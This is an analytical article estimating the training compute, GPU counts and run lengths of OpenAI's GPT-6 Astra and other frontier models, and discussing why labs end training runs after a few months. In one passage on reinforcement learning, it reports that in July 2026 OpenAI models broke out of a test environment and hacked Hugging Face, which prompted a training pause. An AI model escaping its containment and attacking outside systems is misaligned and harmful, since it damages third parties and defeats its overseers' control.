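OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The company said it trained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate site in Texas, in its largest training run yet, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs but would not discuss internal details. OpenAI has not published the length of the run or, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's size.

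Jensen Huang of NVIDIA wrote on X that OpenAI had used more than 100,000 "Grace Blackwell" chips in "NVLink72" racks. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) gives the figure as GPUs in its headline but as "server racks" in its text. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that 100,000 GPUs fill about 1,400 racks, while 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million GPUs. That would be about 12 times the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest known data center (calculated). "Grace Blackwell chips" could also mean superchips with two GPUs each, which would double the count, but Brockman spoke of GPUs.

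The type of chip is fairly clear, because OpenAI lists the site in Abilene, Texas, among the GB200 supercomputers on which it trains frontier models. P is therefore about 2,500 TFLOP/s per GPU in BF16, but U and T are unknown. The next table gives calculated figures for the compute that 100,000 of these GPUs would supply.

| Run length | U = 20% of BF16 peak | U = 35% of BF16 peak | 35%, then sped up by FP8 |
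|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 60 days | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 4.5 × 10²⁶ | 7.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 90 days | 3.9 × 10²⁶ | 6.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |
| 120 days | 5.2 × 10²⁶ | 9.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²⁷ |

The last column uses the 1.59x speedup that NVIDIA measured when it switched its Llama benchmark to FP8. This column applies only to a model that would reach 35% of the BF16 peak using BF16 arithmetic. DeepSeek-V3 reached 35% of the BF16 peak with FP8 already in use, so the middle column applies to models like it.

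The 20% column is better supported if Astra is a sparse model, and a 2026 run by Microsoft adds to the evidence. Lockwood, in *MAI-1*, summarizes Microsoft's figures for MAI-Base-1, which has a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active. Microsoft pre-trained it on 30 trillion tokens with 8,192 GB200 GPUs. The job lasted about 510 hours, including 51 hours of overhead. The 6ND formula gives C as 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so U was 17% over the full 510 hours and 19% without the overhead (calculated). Microsoft reports an MFU of about 20%.

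Lockwood also gives a speed of 2.2 million tokens per GPU per second, but the totals imply 2,200 (calculated).

Microsoft raised MFU from 18% to 22% on an early GB200 setup, according to *MAI-Thinking-1 技术报告阅读*, zrss's reading notes on the company's report. The largest single gain listed came from letting network cards read and write GPU memory directly, which made training about 1.1 times as fast. On a 100,000-GPU run, the same gain would save about 9,000 GPUs (calculated).

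### Narrowing Astra's run length

If "largest-ever" refers to compute and not just to the number of GPUs, the run must have used more compute than GPT-4.5's, which sets a minimum for T. Passing the middle estimate for GPT-4.5, 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would take 100,000 GPUs about 30 days at 35% utilization or 53 days at 20%. Passing Grok 4 would take 66 or 116 days (all times calculated), so Astra may or may not have used more compute.

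The upper limit comes from dates in *GPT-6* (Thompson, 2026), a page that tracks news about the model. It puts the start around January 2026 and the end of pre-training around July. That would be about 180 days, and 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 20% utilization or 1.4 × 10²⁷ at 35% (calculated). The end date is plausible because OpenAI was publishing mathematical results from an internal version of Astra by August 1.

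The evidence for the start date is much weaker. Thompson quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying on March 12 that the company was "training right now" in Abilene, and takes him to mean GPT-6. But according to the same page, GPT-5.5 finished training in March, and Brockman described GPT-5.5 as a new pre-train, so Altman may have meant that model. If OpenAI began training Astra only after it finished GPT-5.5, Astra's pre-training took at most four months.

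Artificial Analysis gives Astra's knowledge cutoff as April 2026, so some training must have happened after March. The cutoff does not show when the run started, because developers can add recent text late in a run.

The evidence is consistent with a run of one to six months and, without an FP8 speedup, a total of roughly 2 × 10²⁶ to 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The total for any given length could be somewhat higher because OpenAI said "more than" 100,000 GPUs.

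### Reinforcement learning adds a second calculation

These estimates cover pre-training only. Aidan Clark, a research vice president at OpenAI, said the 100,000 GPUs were for pre-training, according to 吕 (2026) in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. On its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI also credits large investments in reinforcement learning, and that compute has to be counted separately.

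In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the developer updates the model to make the better attempts more likely. The attempts are called rollouts. A GPU writes them one token at a time and has to read parameters from memory for every token, so its arithmetic units are mostly idle. A run with both stages therefore needs two values of U:

GPU-hours = (C_pre / U_pre + C_RL / U_RL) / (P × 3,600)

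Developers often put the two jobs on different machines. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes AMD's software, in which a learner updates the model and a separate pool of engines generates rollouts. In synchronous mode, the learner trains on rollouts from the current version of the model, so each side spends time waiting for the other. In asynchronous mode, both keep working, but the learner trains on rollouts from a slightly older version. AMD used asynchronous mode for one stage and synchronous mode for the next.

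The division can be uneven, as it was when Microsoft turned MAI-Base-1 into MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model that Microsoft AI (2026) considers competitive with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to Lockwood, the largest reinforcement learning job used 4,096 GPUs for rollouts and 768 for learning, so 84% of the GPUs were generating text.

These numbers give a rough value for U_RL. Generating a token takes about 2N FLOP and training on it takes about 6N. If the learner uses every token once and both pools stay busy, the rollout GPUs do a quarter of the arithmetic with 84% of the hardware, so each does one-sixteenth as much useful work as a learner GPU. With an assumed MFU of 20% on the learner GPUs, the average over all 4,864 GPUs is about 4% (all calculated). The real average could be higher or lower, because the estimate leaves out the grader's work and any rollouts that Microsoft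 discarded.

At such low utilization, a modest amount of extra compute takes a lot of GPU time. Epoch AI assumed that reinforcement learning for OpenAI's o-series reasoning models took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train the model they started from. Suppose a lab has finished 100 days of pre-training at 20% utilization and keeps the same number of GPUs. At 4.2% utilization, reinforcement learning would add five days at the low end of that range and 143 days at the high end (calculated). Beam's developers used 2.2 times as many GPU-hours for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, compared with 1.43 times at the high end of this example.

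Reinforcement learning lengthens T, because it starts from a pre-trained model, and it gives the run a second G. Microsoft's second G was 4,864 GPUs, compared with 8,192 for its first. A lab that wants to finish sooner can enlarge the rollout pool more easily than a pre-training cluster, because separate attempts do not depend on each other.

Reinforcement learning also helps explain why total compute does not rise with every model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues that OpenAI had not yet learned how to scale post-training productively, and that market pressure left it little time to learn. The article predicted that OpenAI's next flagship would use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's description of Astra as its largest run fits that prediction.

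Decisions unrelated to hardware can lengthen this stage. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold afterwards. A two-week stop added to a 90-day run lowers whole-run utilization by 13% if the GPUs stay idle (calculated). If the lab gives them other work, T still grows by two weeks, but the run's GPU-hours don't increase.

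### Runs across several sites

A lab can also connect data centers and train one model on all of them. The chips then add up across sites:

C = T × (G₁ × P₁ × U₁ + G₂ × P₂ × U₂ + …)

An outsider who knows the chip count at only one site of a multi-site run will underestimate G, and will overestimate T when working back from a known total. OpenAI's list of GB200 supercomputers includes Microsoft's Fairwater sites as well as Abilene, but a company can use several sites for separate runs. The statements about Astra's pre-training mention only Texas.

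Electric power is one reason to spread a run out. SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training* describes how Google could connect its data centers in Ohio with those in Iowa and Nebraska to supply several gigawatts for one model. Thompson's page repeats a secondhand story from 2024 that a Microsoft engineer said more than 100,000 H100s in one state would bring down the power grid. That is no longer a limit, if it ever was, since Astra's GPUs in Texas have the peak speed of about 250,000 H100s (calculated).

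Splitting a run across sites adds the time it takes to combine their gradients. In the simplest arrangement, data parallelism, the sites exchange gradients once per update. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, that means sending 2 TB in each direction, which takes 1.6 seconds over a link of 10 terabits per second. If an update otherwise takes ten seconds and the exchange cannot overlap with computing, a 100-day run takes 116 days. Keeping to 100 days would require about 19% more GPUs, because the computing for each update would have to fit into 8.4 seconds. Distance adds little delay, since a signal crosses 1,000 km of optical fiber in about 5 milliseconds (all calculated).

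Reinforcement learning is easier to split across sites. The learner must send updated parameters to the rollout machines from time to time, but those machines send back mostly text, so they can be at another site without slowing the learner much.

### Sizing runs of 10²⁷ and 10²⁸ FLOP

The next table gives the number of GPUs needed to finish each run's pre-training in 100 days on one well-connected cluster. All the figures are calculated.

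| GPU and utilization | Useful TFLOP/s per GPU | GPUs for 10²⁷ FLOP | GPUs for 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 35% of BF16 peak | 346 | 334,000 | 3.3 million |
| Blackwell GPU in GB200, 20% | 500 | 231,000 | 2.3 million |
| Blackwell GPU in GB200, 35% | 875 | 132,000 | 1.3 million |
| The same, sped up by FP8 | 1,391 | 83,000 | 830,000 |

An independent estimate agrees with the H100 row. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an Epoch AI researcher named You says a 10²⁷ FLOP run would take at least 200,000 GPUs and probably more. With 200,000 H100s at 35% utilization, the run would last 167 days (calculated).

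A lab may need to order more accelerators than the table shows. MAI-Base-1 ran on groups of 64 GPUs, although a GB200 rack holds 72. If the other eight in each rack were spares, Microsoft needed 9,216 GPUs to keep 8,192 working, and a lab that did the same would need 12.5% more GB200s than the table shows (calculated).

Existing sites could host a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Colossus 2 has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, or about 590,000 of the GB200's GPUs. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would need 2.2 times that capacity at 35% utilization and 3.9 times at 20% (all calculated). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, one site could host the 10²⁸ FLOP run by about mid-2027 at 35% utilization or early 2028 at 20% (calculated).

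A forecast for one site gives a similar date. Lee expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be capable of more than 225 GPT-4-sized training runs a month by the end of 2027. That is about 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP a month, so the site could finish a 10²⁸ FLOP run in a little over two months (calculated). Both dates assume that the owner gives the whole site to one run.

Training compute has grown faster than the largest sites. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, while the largest sites have doubled in capacity every seven months, or 3.3x a year (calculated). If both trends continue, labs will have to make up the difference with longer runs, more sites per run, a larger share of each site or more useful work from each chip.

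### What another 400,000 GPUs could do

In the same post about Astra, Huang wrote that 400,000 more GPUs were "coming online next". The Next Web notes that it is still unclear where they will go, when they will arrive and who will pay for them. All the figures in the table are calculated on the assumption that these GPUs are equivalent to the GB200's and that one run can use them all.

| Use of the 400,000 GPUs | At 20% of BF16 peak | At 35% of BF16 peak |
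|---|---|---|
| One run of 100 days | 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 3.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| One run of 10²⁷ FLOP | 58 days | 33 days |
| Several runs of 10²⁷ FLOP, 100 days each | one, with 169,000 GPUs left over | three, with 3,000 GPUs left over |
| One run of 10²⁸ FLOP | 579 days | 331 days |

Adding the 100,000 GPUs used for Astra would give the 100-day run 25% more compute. The 10²⁸ FLOP run would still take 265 days, even at 35% utilization (calculated), so this order of chips is too small for it.

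The 33-day run is the least certain entry. Its compute is below 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the level at which utilization starts to fall for a 30-day run in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulation. But that simulation assumed GPUs never fail, and at Llama 3's failure rate a cluster of 400,000 would stop every few minutes. Three separate runs avoid much of this problem, because a failure in one does not interrupt the others.

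OpenAI is also unlikely to put all 400,000 into training one model. Tying up about half of the company's GPUs for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", You told Transformer, because OpenAI needs them to serve customers and run experiments. Past spending supports this. At $2 per GPU-hour, training GPT-4.5 would have cost about $370 million by the middle estimate, or 7% of the $5 billion that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on research and training compute in 2024 (calculated).

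Transformer cites an estimate that 44% of OpenAI's compute goes to serving customers. Reserving that share of the new GPUs for customers would leave 224,000. Using all of them at 20% utilization, one training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 103 days (calculated), with no GPUs left for experiments.

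## How long training runs have lasted and why labs stop at a few months

With its 2025 inputs, the timing model gives a longest worthwhile run of about nine months. Frontier runs with known or estimated lengths have mostly taken two to five months. Runs have been getting longer, so part of this gap may close. The rest must come from factors the model leaves out, such as competition, other uses for the chips and the risk of mistakes.

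### The 2023 test of the timing model

The 2023 critique of the timing model also tested the model on data from several Epoch AI datasets. The merged list had 746 training runs, but only 95 were usable, mostly because the rest had no recorded length. The longest of the 95 was a 2019 run that lasted 4,320 hours, or six months.

That run exceeded one version of the limit, the critique's 5.4 months for rising budgets and a newer estimate of software progress. With the slower software rate from the original 2022 report, the limit is 6.5 months, which is longer than the run. The limits for the other cases were all above nine months. The data therefore fit most versions of the model, but this is weak support because they would fit almost any limit above six months.

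Developers did not seem to choose run lengths the way the model describes. A lab that wanted the most compute per dollar would train on recent chips, but the average run used a GPU design that was 2.54 years old, which provided roughly half the computing speed per dollar of the newest design. For runs above 10²⁰ FLOP, the average age was three years. The model also implies that, among runs from the same year, longer ones should use less cost-effective chips because their developers had to buy them earlier. The data showed no such relationship in any year except 2016, which had only four runs.

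Another explanation for the age of the chips, given in the critique itself, is that labs keep using chips they already own. A lab could time its purchases well and still train on three-year-old GPUs.

Longer runs also got more compute per dollar, which the critique cited as a sign that developers could have gained by training for longer. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the timing model itself predicts that compute per dollar rises almost in proportion to length for runs far below the limit, as most of the 95 runs were.

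The critique concluded, with more than 95% confidence, that the model does not describe how developers had chosen run lengths. It still found the limits plausible, and gave six months as a rough maximum for run length until 2030.

Jaime Sevilla, first author of the 2022 report, later replied that the limit still holds as an upper bound. He believed developers mostly weigh the improvement they see from further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. He expected a limit of about a year to roughly hold as long as hardware and software kept improving at recent rates. The two positions are compatible, since a lab that cares about speed as well as compute will stop before it reaches the limit.

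### Is run length still growing?

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that training times for frontier language models had grown by about 1.4x a year since 2020 (90% interval 1.3x to 1.5x). The estimate is based on 38 models with an estimated training time that were among the five largest by compute when they were released. If the trend continues, runs will reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The interval is wide mainly because the limit could be anywhere from 6.1 to 14.2 months, and runs growing at 1.4x a year would take two and a half years to go from the lower figure to the higher (calculated).

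Longer runs have been an important source of growth in training compute. An Epoch AI analysis splits the growth since 2018 among three of the four terms in C = G × P × U × T. Each term's share is the logarithm of its growth rate divided by the sum of the three logarithms.

| Term | Growth per year | Share of compute growth (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips, G | 1.69x | 41% |
| Run length, T | 1.53x | 33% |
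| Peak speed of each chip, P | 1.41x | 27% |

Run length grew faster here than in the 38-model sample because the two analyses cover different models and years. Epoch AI left out utilization, for which it had only 22 estimates. Those estimates suggest that utilization grew 1.1x a year, which would account for about 7% of the total.

If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, compute growth would slow from 4.2x a year to 2.7x. To prevent that, the number of chips per run would have to grow 2.6x a year instead of 1.69x (both calculated).

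It is hard to tell whether 2026 runs fit the trend, because only one of those described so far is clearly a candidate for the top five. Extending the trend backwards from May 2027 gives calculated run lengths of about two months when GPT-4 was released, four months when GPT-4.5 was released and seven months when GPT-6 Astra was released. GPT-4's run was longer than the trend predicts, and GPT-4.5's was close to it. Astra's pre-training took at most six months, which is shorter than the trend predicts. Microsoft's and Beam's runs took only three weeks, but they used far less compute than the largest models, so they are weak evidence about run lengths at the frontier.

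Astra could be back near the line if its training time includes reinforcement learning. The period from the January start given on Thompson's page, *GPT-6*, to the September release is about eight months. It is about five months if OpenAI began only after finishing GPT-5.5.

Both totals include the two-week pause in reinforcement learning in August. Smaller training jobs and evaluations continued during it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*, so some of the chips stayed in use.

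The end of a run is also getting harder to identify. OpenAI used to stop training a model when it reached a certain point, Muppidi reported for The Information. Peter Hoeschele, who runs OpenAI's Stargate data center team, said at an event that models are now ideally "constantly going through sampling and training". Pre-training still has a start and a finish, but the later stages may continue until the next release. This may be why some industry figures exceed published run lengths. For example, Mikhail Parakhin, a former head of Microsoft's Bing search engine, wrote in August 2024 that training takes at least six months.

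### The cost of a late release

Sevilla is inferring from outside the labs when he says they stop early to avoid losing customers and attention. Labs rarely explain in public why a run ended when it did.

A lab gives up fairly little by stopping early. Training for nine months instead of three on the same cluster triples the training compute, C. If the lab also chooses a larger model to suit the extra compute, the equation that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted implies a reduction of about 16% in the part of the loss that training can remove (calculated).

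Delaying a release can use up much of a lab's lead. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* suggests that abilities first seen in frontier models are likely to be widely available in less than a year, because open models that run on a personal computer catch up quickly. A lab that releases the same model six months later loses at least half of the time before free alternatives match it. The extra training has to improve the model enough to make up for the lost time.

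Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave a mixed account of competition in a 2025 podcast interview, Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next*. He called AI research more competitive than ever but argued against shipping small updates to get ahead of a rival for a few weeks or months. He also said, a few days after Google released Gemini 3, that OpenAI had comparable internal models and would release them soon. The first remark is about research strategy and the second is about release dates, and a lab can resist competitive pressure on one but not the other.

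### Better methods and bigger budgets

Sevilla and colleagues assumed that a lab more or less fixes its training recipe at the start. But according to the 2023 critique, people associated with EleutherAI said that researchers sometimes adopt a new method partway through, which makes the run longer, and that GPT-4's training took longer because OpenAI changed hardware midway. The claim about GPT-4 is secondhand, and the leaked account of the run mentions only A100s.

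New methods are a stronger reason to finish quickly than new chips are, because labs take a long time to put new chips to use. *GTC 2026 recap* (Lockwood, 2026) notes that Microsoft had its first GB200 NVL72 rack running in October 2024. OpenAI released its first model trained partly on GB200s, GPT-5.2, 14 months later, in December 2025, and its first trained entirely on them, GPT-5.3-Codex, after 16 months, in February 2026. So if a new chip arrives in the middle of a nine-month run, the lab could lose little by continuing on its old chips.

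Growing budgets matter more. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute spending is rising by 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. The 8.6-month limit leaves out budget growth, so the next table adds it back to the timing model, with hardware progress at 1.35x a year. The table's run lengths are all calculated, and they assume that spending on a single run grows as fast as the company's total compute spending.

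| Software progress per year | Budget growth per year | Best length if the cluster is fixed | Best length if the lab adds chips during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3x | 4.8 months | 6.6 months |
| 3x | 4x | 4.3 months | 6.2 months |
| 10x | 3x | 3.2 months | 3.9 months |
| 10x | 4x | 3.0 months | 3.7 months |

The last two rows are close to the 90 days that many large runs have taken. They use Ho's best guess for software progress, which is very uncertain, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, the timing model can produce three-month runs without taking competition into account.

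### Most compute goes to experiments

Direct evidence from OpenAI indicates that final training runs have to compete for chips. Chen told Core Memory that the company spends more compute on exploratory research than on training the models it releases. Every one to two months, he and a colleague rank about 300 projects and allocate compute accordingly. A nine-month run would have to keep its compute allocation through at least four of these reviews.

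Epoch AI used press reports of OpenAI's finances to estimate how the company split its compute spending in 2024. It estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) and $1.8 billion on running models for users. The R&D total is uncertain. OpenAI reported $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but it spread its research costs over several years, so Epoch AI assumed that true research spending was $2 billion. The underlying documents also date from September 2024, so they include projections for the last quarter.

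Epoch AI then estimated that the final training runs, which directly produced the models OpenAI released, cost about $500 million in total, most of it for GPT-4.5. The remaining $4.5 billion paid for work such as generating synthetic data, doing basic research, training models that OpenAI never released, and testing designs before committing to them (known as "derisking" runs).

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) repeated the exercise for two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. The last column converts each share into days of the company's whole R&D compute budget.

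| Company and period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Equivalent days of R&D spending (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 35 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 82 |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 45 |

MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models, whose cost is especially uncertain. Denain and Wu had to convert estimated FLOP into dollars for most models in the table, assuming an MFU of 15 to 35% for pre-training and a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Those ranges alone allow a nearly fivefold difference in cost (calculated).

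The shares also measure spending rather than arithmetic. Experiments usually keep GPUs less busy than a final run does, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between tests. If GPU utilization is half as high in experiments, OpenAI's final runs made up 9.6% of the spending but about 17% of the R&D arithmetic (calculated).

Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, out of about $9.7 billion in total expenses. The $4.1 billion figure does not separate final runs from experiments.

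Labs' need for GPUs to run experiments explains why final runs are small, but not why they are short. A run takes the same number of GPU-hours however long it lasts, so a lab with too few GPUs could run it on a third as many for three times as long and still have the same total GPU-hours left for other projects.

OpenAI could have afforded a longer run. By the middle estimates, training GPT-4.5 took about four months and cost $370 million. Using the same cluster for nine months would have cost about $820 million, raising the run's share of R&D compute spending from 7% to 16%. OpenAI could have covered the difference by cutting the rest of its R&D compute spending by a tenth (all figures calculated).

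### Mistakes found late

Sevilla and colleagues list errors and bugs among the reasons for shorter runs, because a serious one can force a lab to discard a half-finished model. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of their report described a worse case, in which changing the optimizer partway through does permanent damage that nobody notices, so all the compute used after the change could be wasted.

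Suppose that such flaws appear at a constant rate λ and that each one sends the lab back to the beginning. The expected time to finish a run of length L is then:

(exp(λL) − 1) / λ

If a fatal flaw forces a run to start over once per 20 months of training on average, a three-month run takes an average of 3.2 months to complete and a nine-month run takes 11.4. The restarts add 8% to the GPU time of the shorter run and 26% to that of the longer one (all calculated).

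This example uses an invented rate, and most known problems have wasted less compute. The second failure in Nemotron 3 Ultra's training, for example, wasted only about 5% of the final compute. Derisking runs should also catch many flaws in advance. The risk of finding a flaw late is a good reason to be careful with a nine-month run, but losses of this size would not be enough reason for a lab to do the same work in three months.

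### Larger clusters instead of longer runs

A lab can increase training compute by adding chips instead of training for longer, and OpenAI's supply of chips has grown quickly. Its data center capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew 4.5x during 2025, from the equivalent of 384,000 H100s to 1.74 million. Frontier training compute has grown slightly more slowly, at 4.2x a year, so OpenAI could have kept up with that trend without making its runs longer or giving them a larger share of its chips.

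The two largest OpenAI runs of recent years fit this pattern. GPT-4.5's estimated cluster equaled 10% to 26% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2024, and Astra's 100,000 GPUs equaled about 15% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 (both percentages are calculated). The growth should continue for now, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the year before.

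Across the industry, though, cluster sizes and run lengths have grown together since 2018. Having more chips therefore does not by itself make labs end runs sooner, but it lets them do so if they have another reason to.

### Three months or nine

Two comparisons help show which reasons are strong enough. The first compares one long run with several short ones. Suppose one lab trains a single model for nine months, while another with an identical cluster trains three models in turn for three months each, using the latest methods every time. The table gives the calculated ratio of the nine-month model's effective compute to that of the second lab's third model, which finishes at the same time. In the last column, both clusters grow by 3.3x a year, the recent rate for the largest sites, and both labs use new chips as soon as they arrive.

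| Software progress per year | Fixed cluster | Cluster growing 3.3x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 3x | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 10x | 0.95 | 0.72 |

If software improves 10x a year, the long run is worse. At 3x a year it is still better, but with a growing cluster its advantage is only 30%, and the second lab has had models to sell since the third month and two chances to learn from its mistakes. In this case, a fairly modest penalty for delay makes three months the better choice.

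The second comparison includes the chips' value after the run. Lockwood cites an analysis that found the value of a GPU's computing time falls by 70 to 80% in two years. At that rate, a chip loses 14 to 18% of its value during a three-month run and 36 to 45% during a nine-month run. With the 2025 inputs and the same end date, the three-month run gets about 1.7 times as much effective compute for each dollar of lost value (all calculated). This reason for shorter runs applies if a lab can get enough chips and has other work for them when the run ends, even without rapid software progress or competition.

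By this reasoning, a one-month run would be better still, but it would leave few chips for other work. Completing GPT-4.5's estimated GPU-hours in nine months would have taken about 29,000 H100s, or 7% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2024. Three months would have taken 86,000 (22%), and one month 257,000 (67%). All these figures are calculated. Running models for users took about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending that year, so a one-month run would have stopped nearly all of its experiments. Competing uses for the cluster are thus a reason to make a run longer, and they may do more to explain why labs avoid runs of a few weeks than why they avoid runs of nine months.
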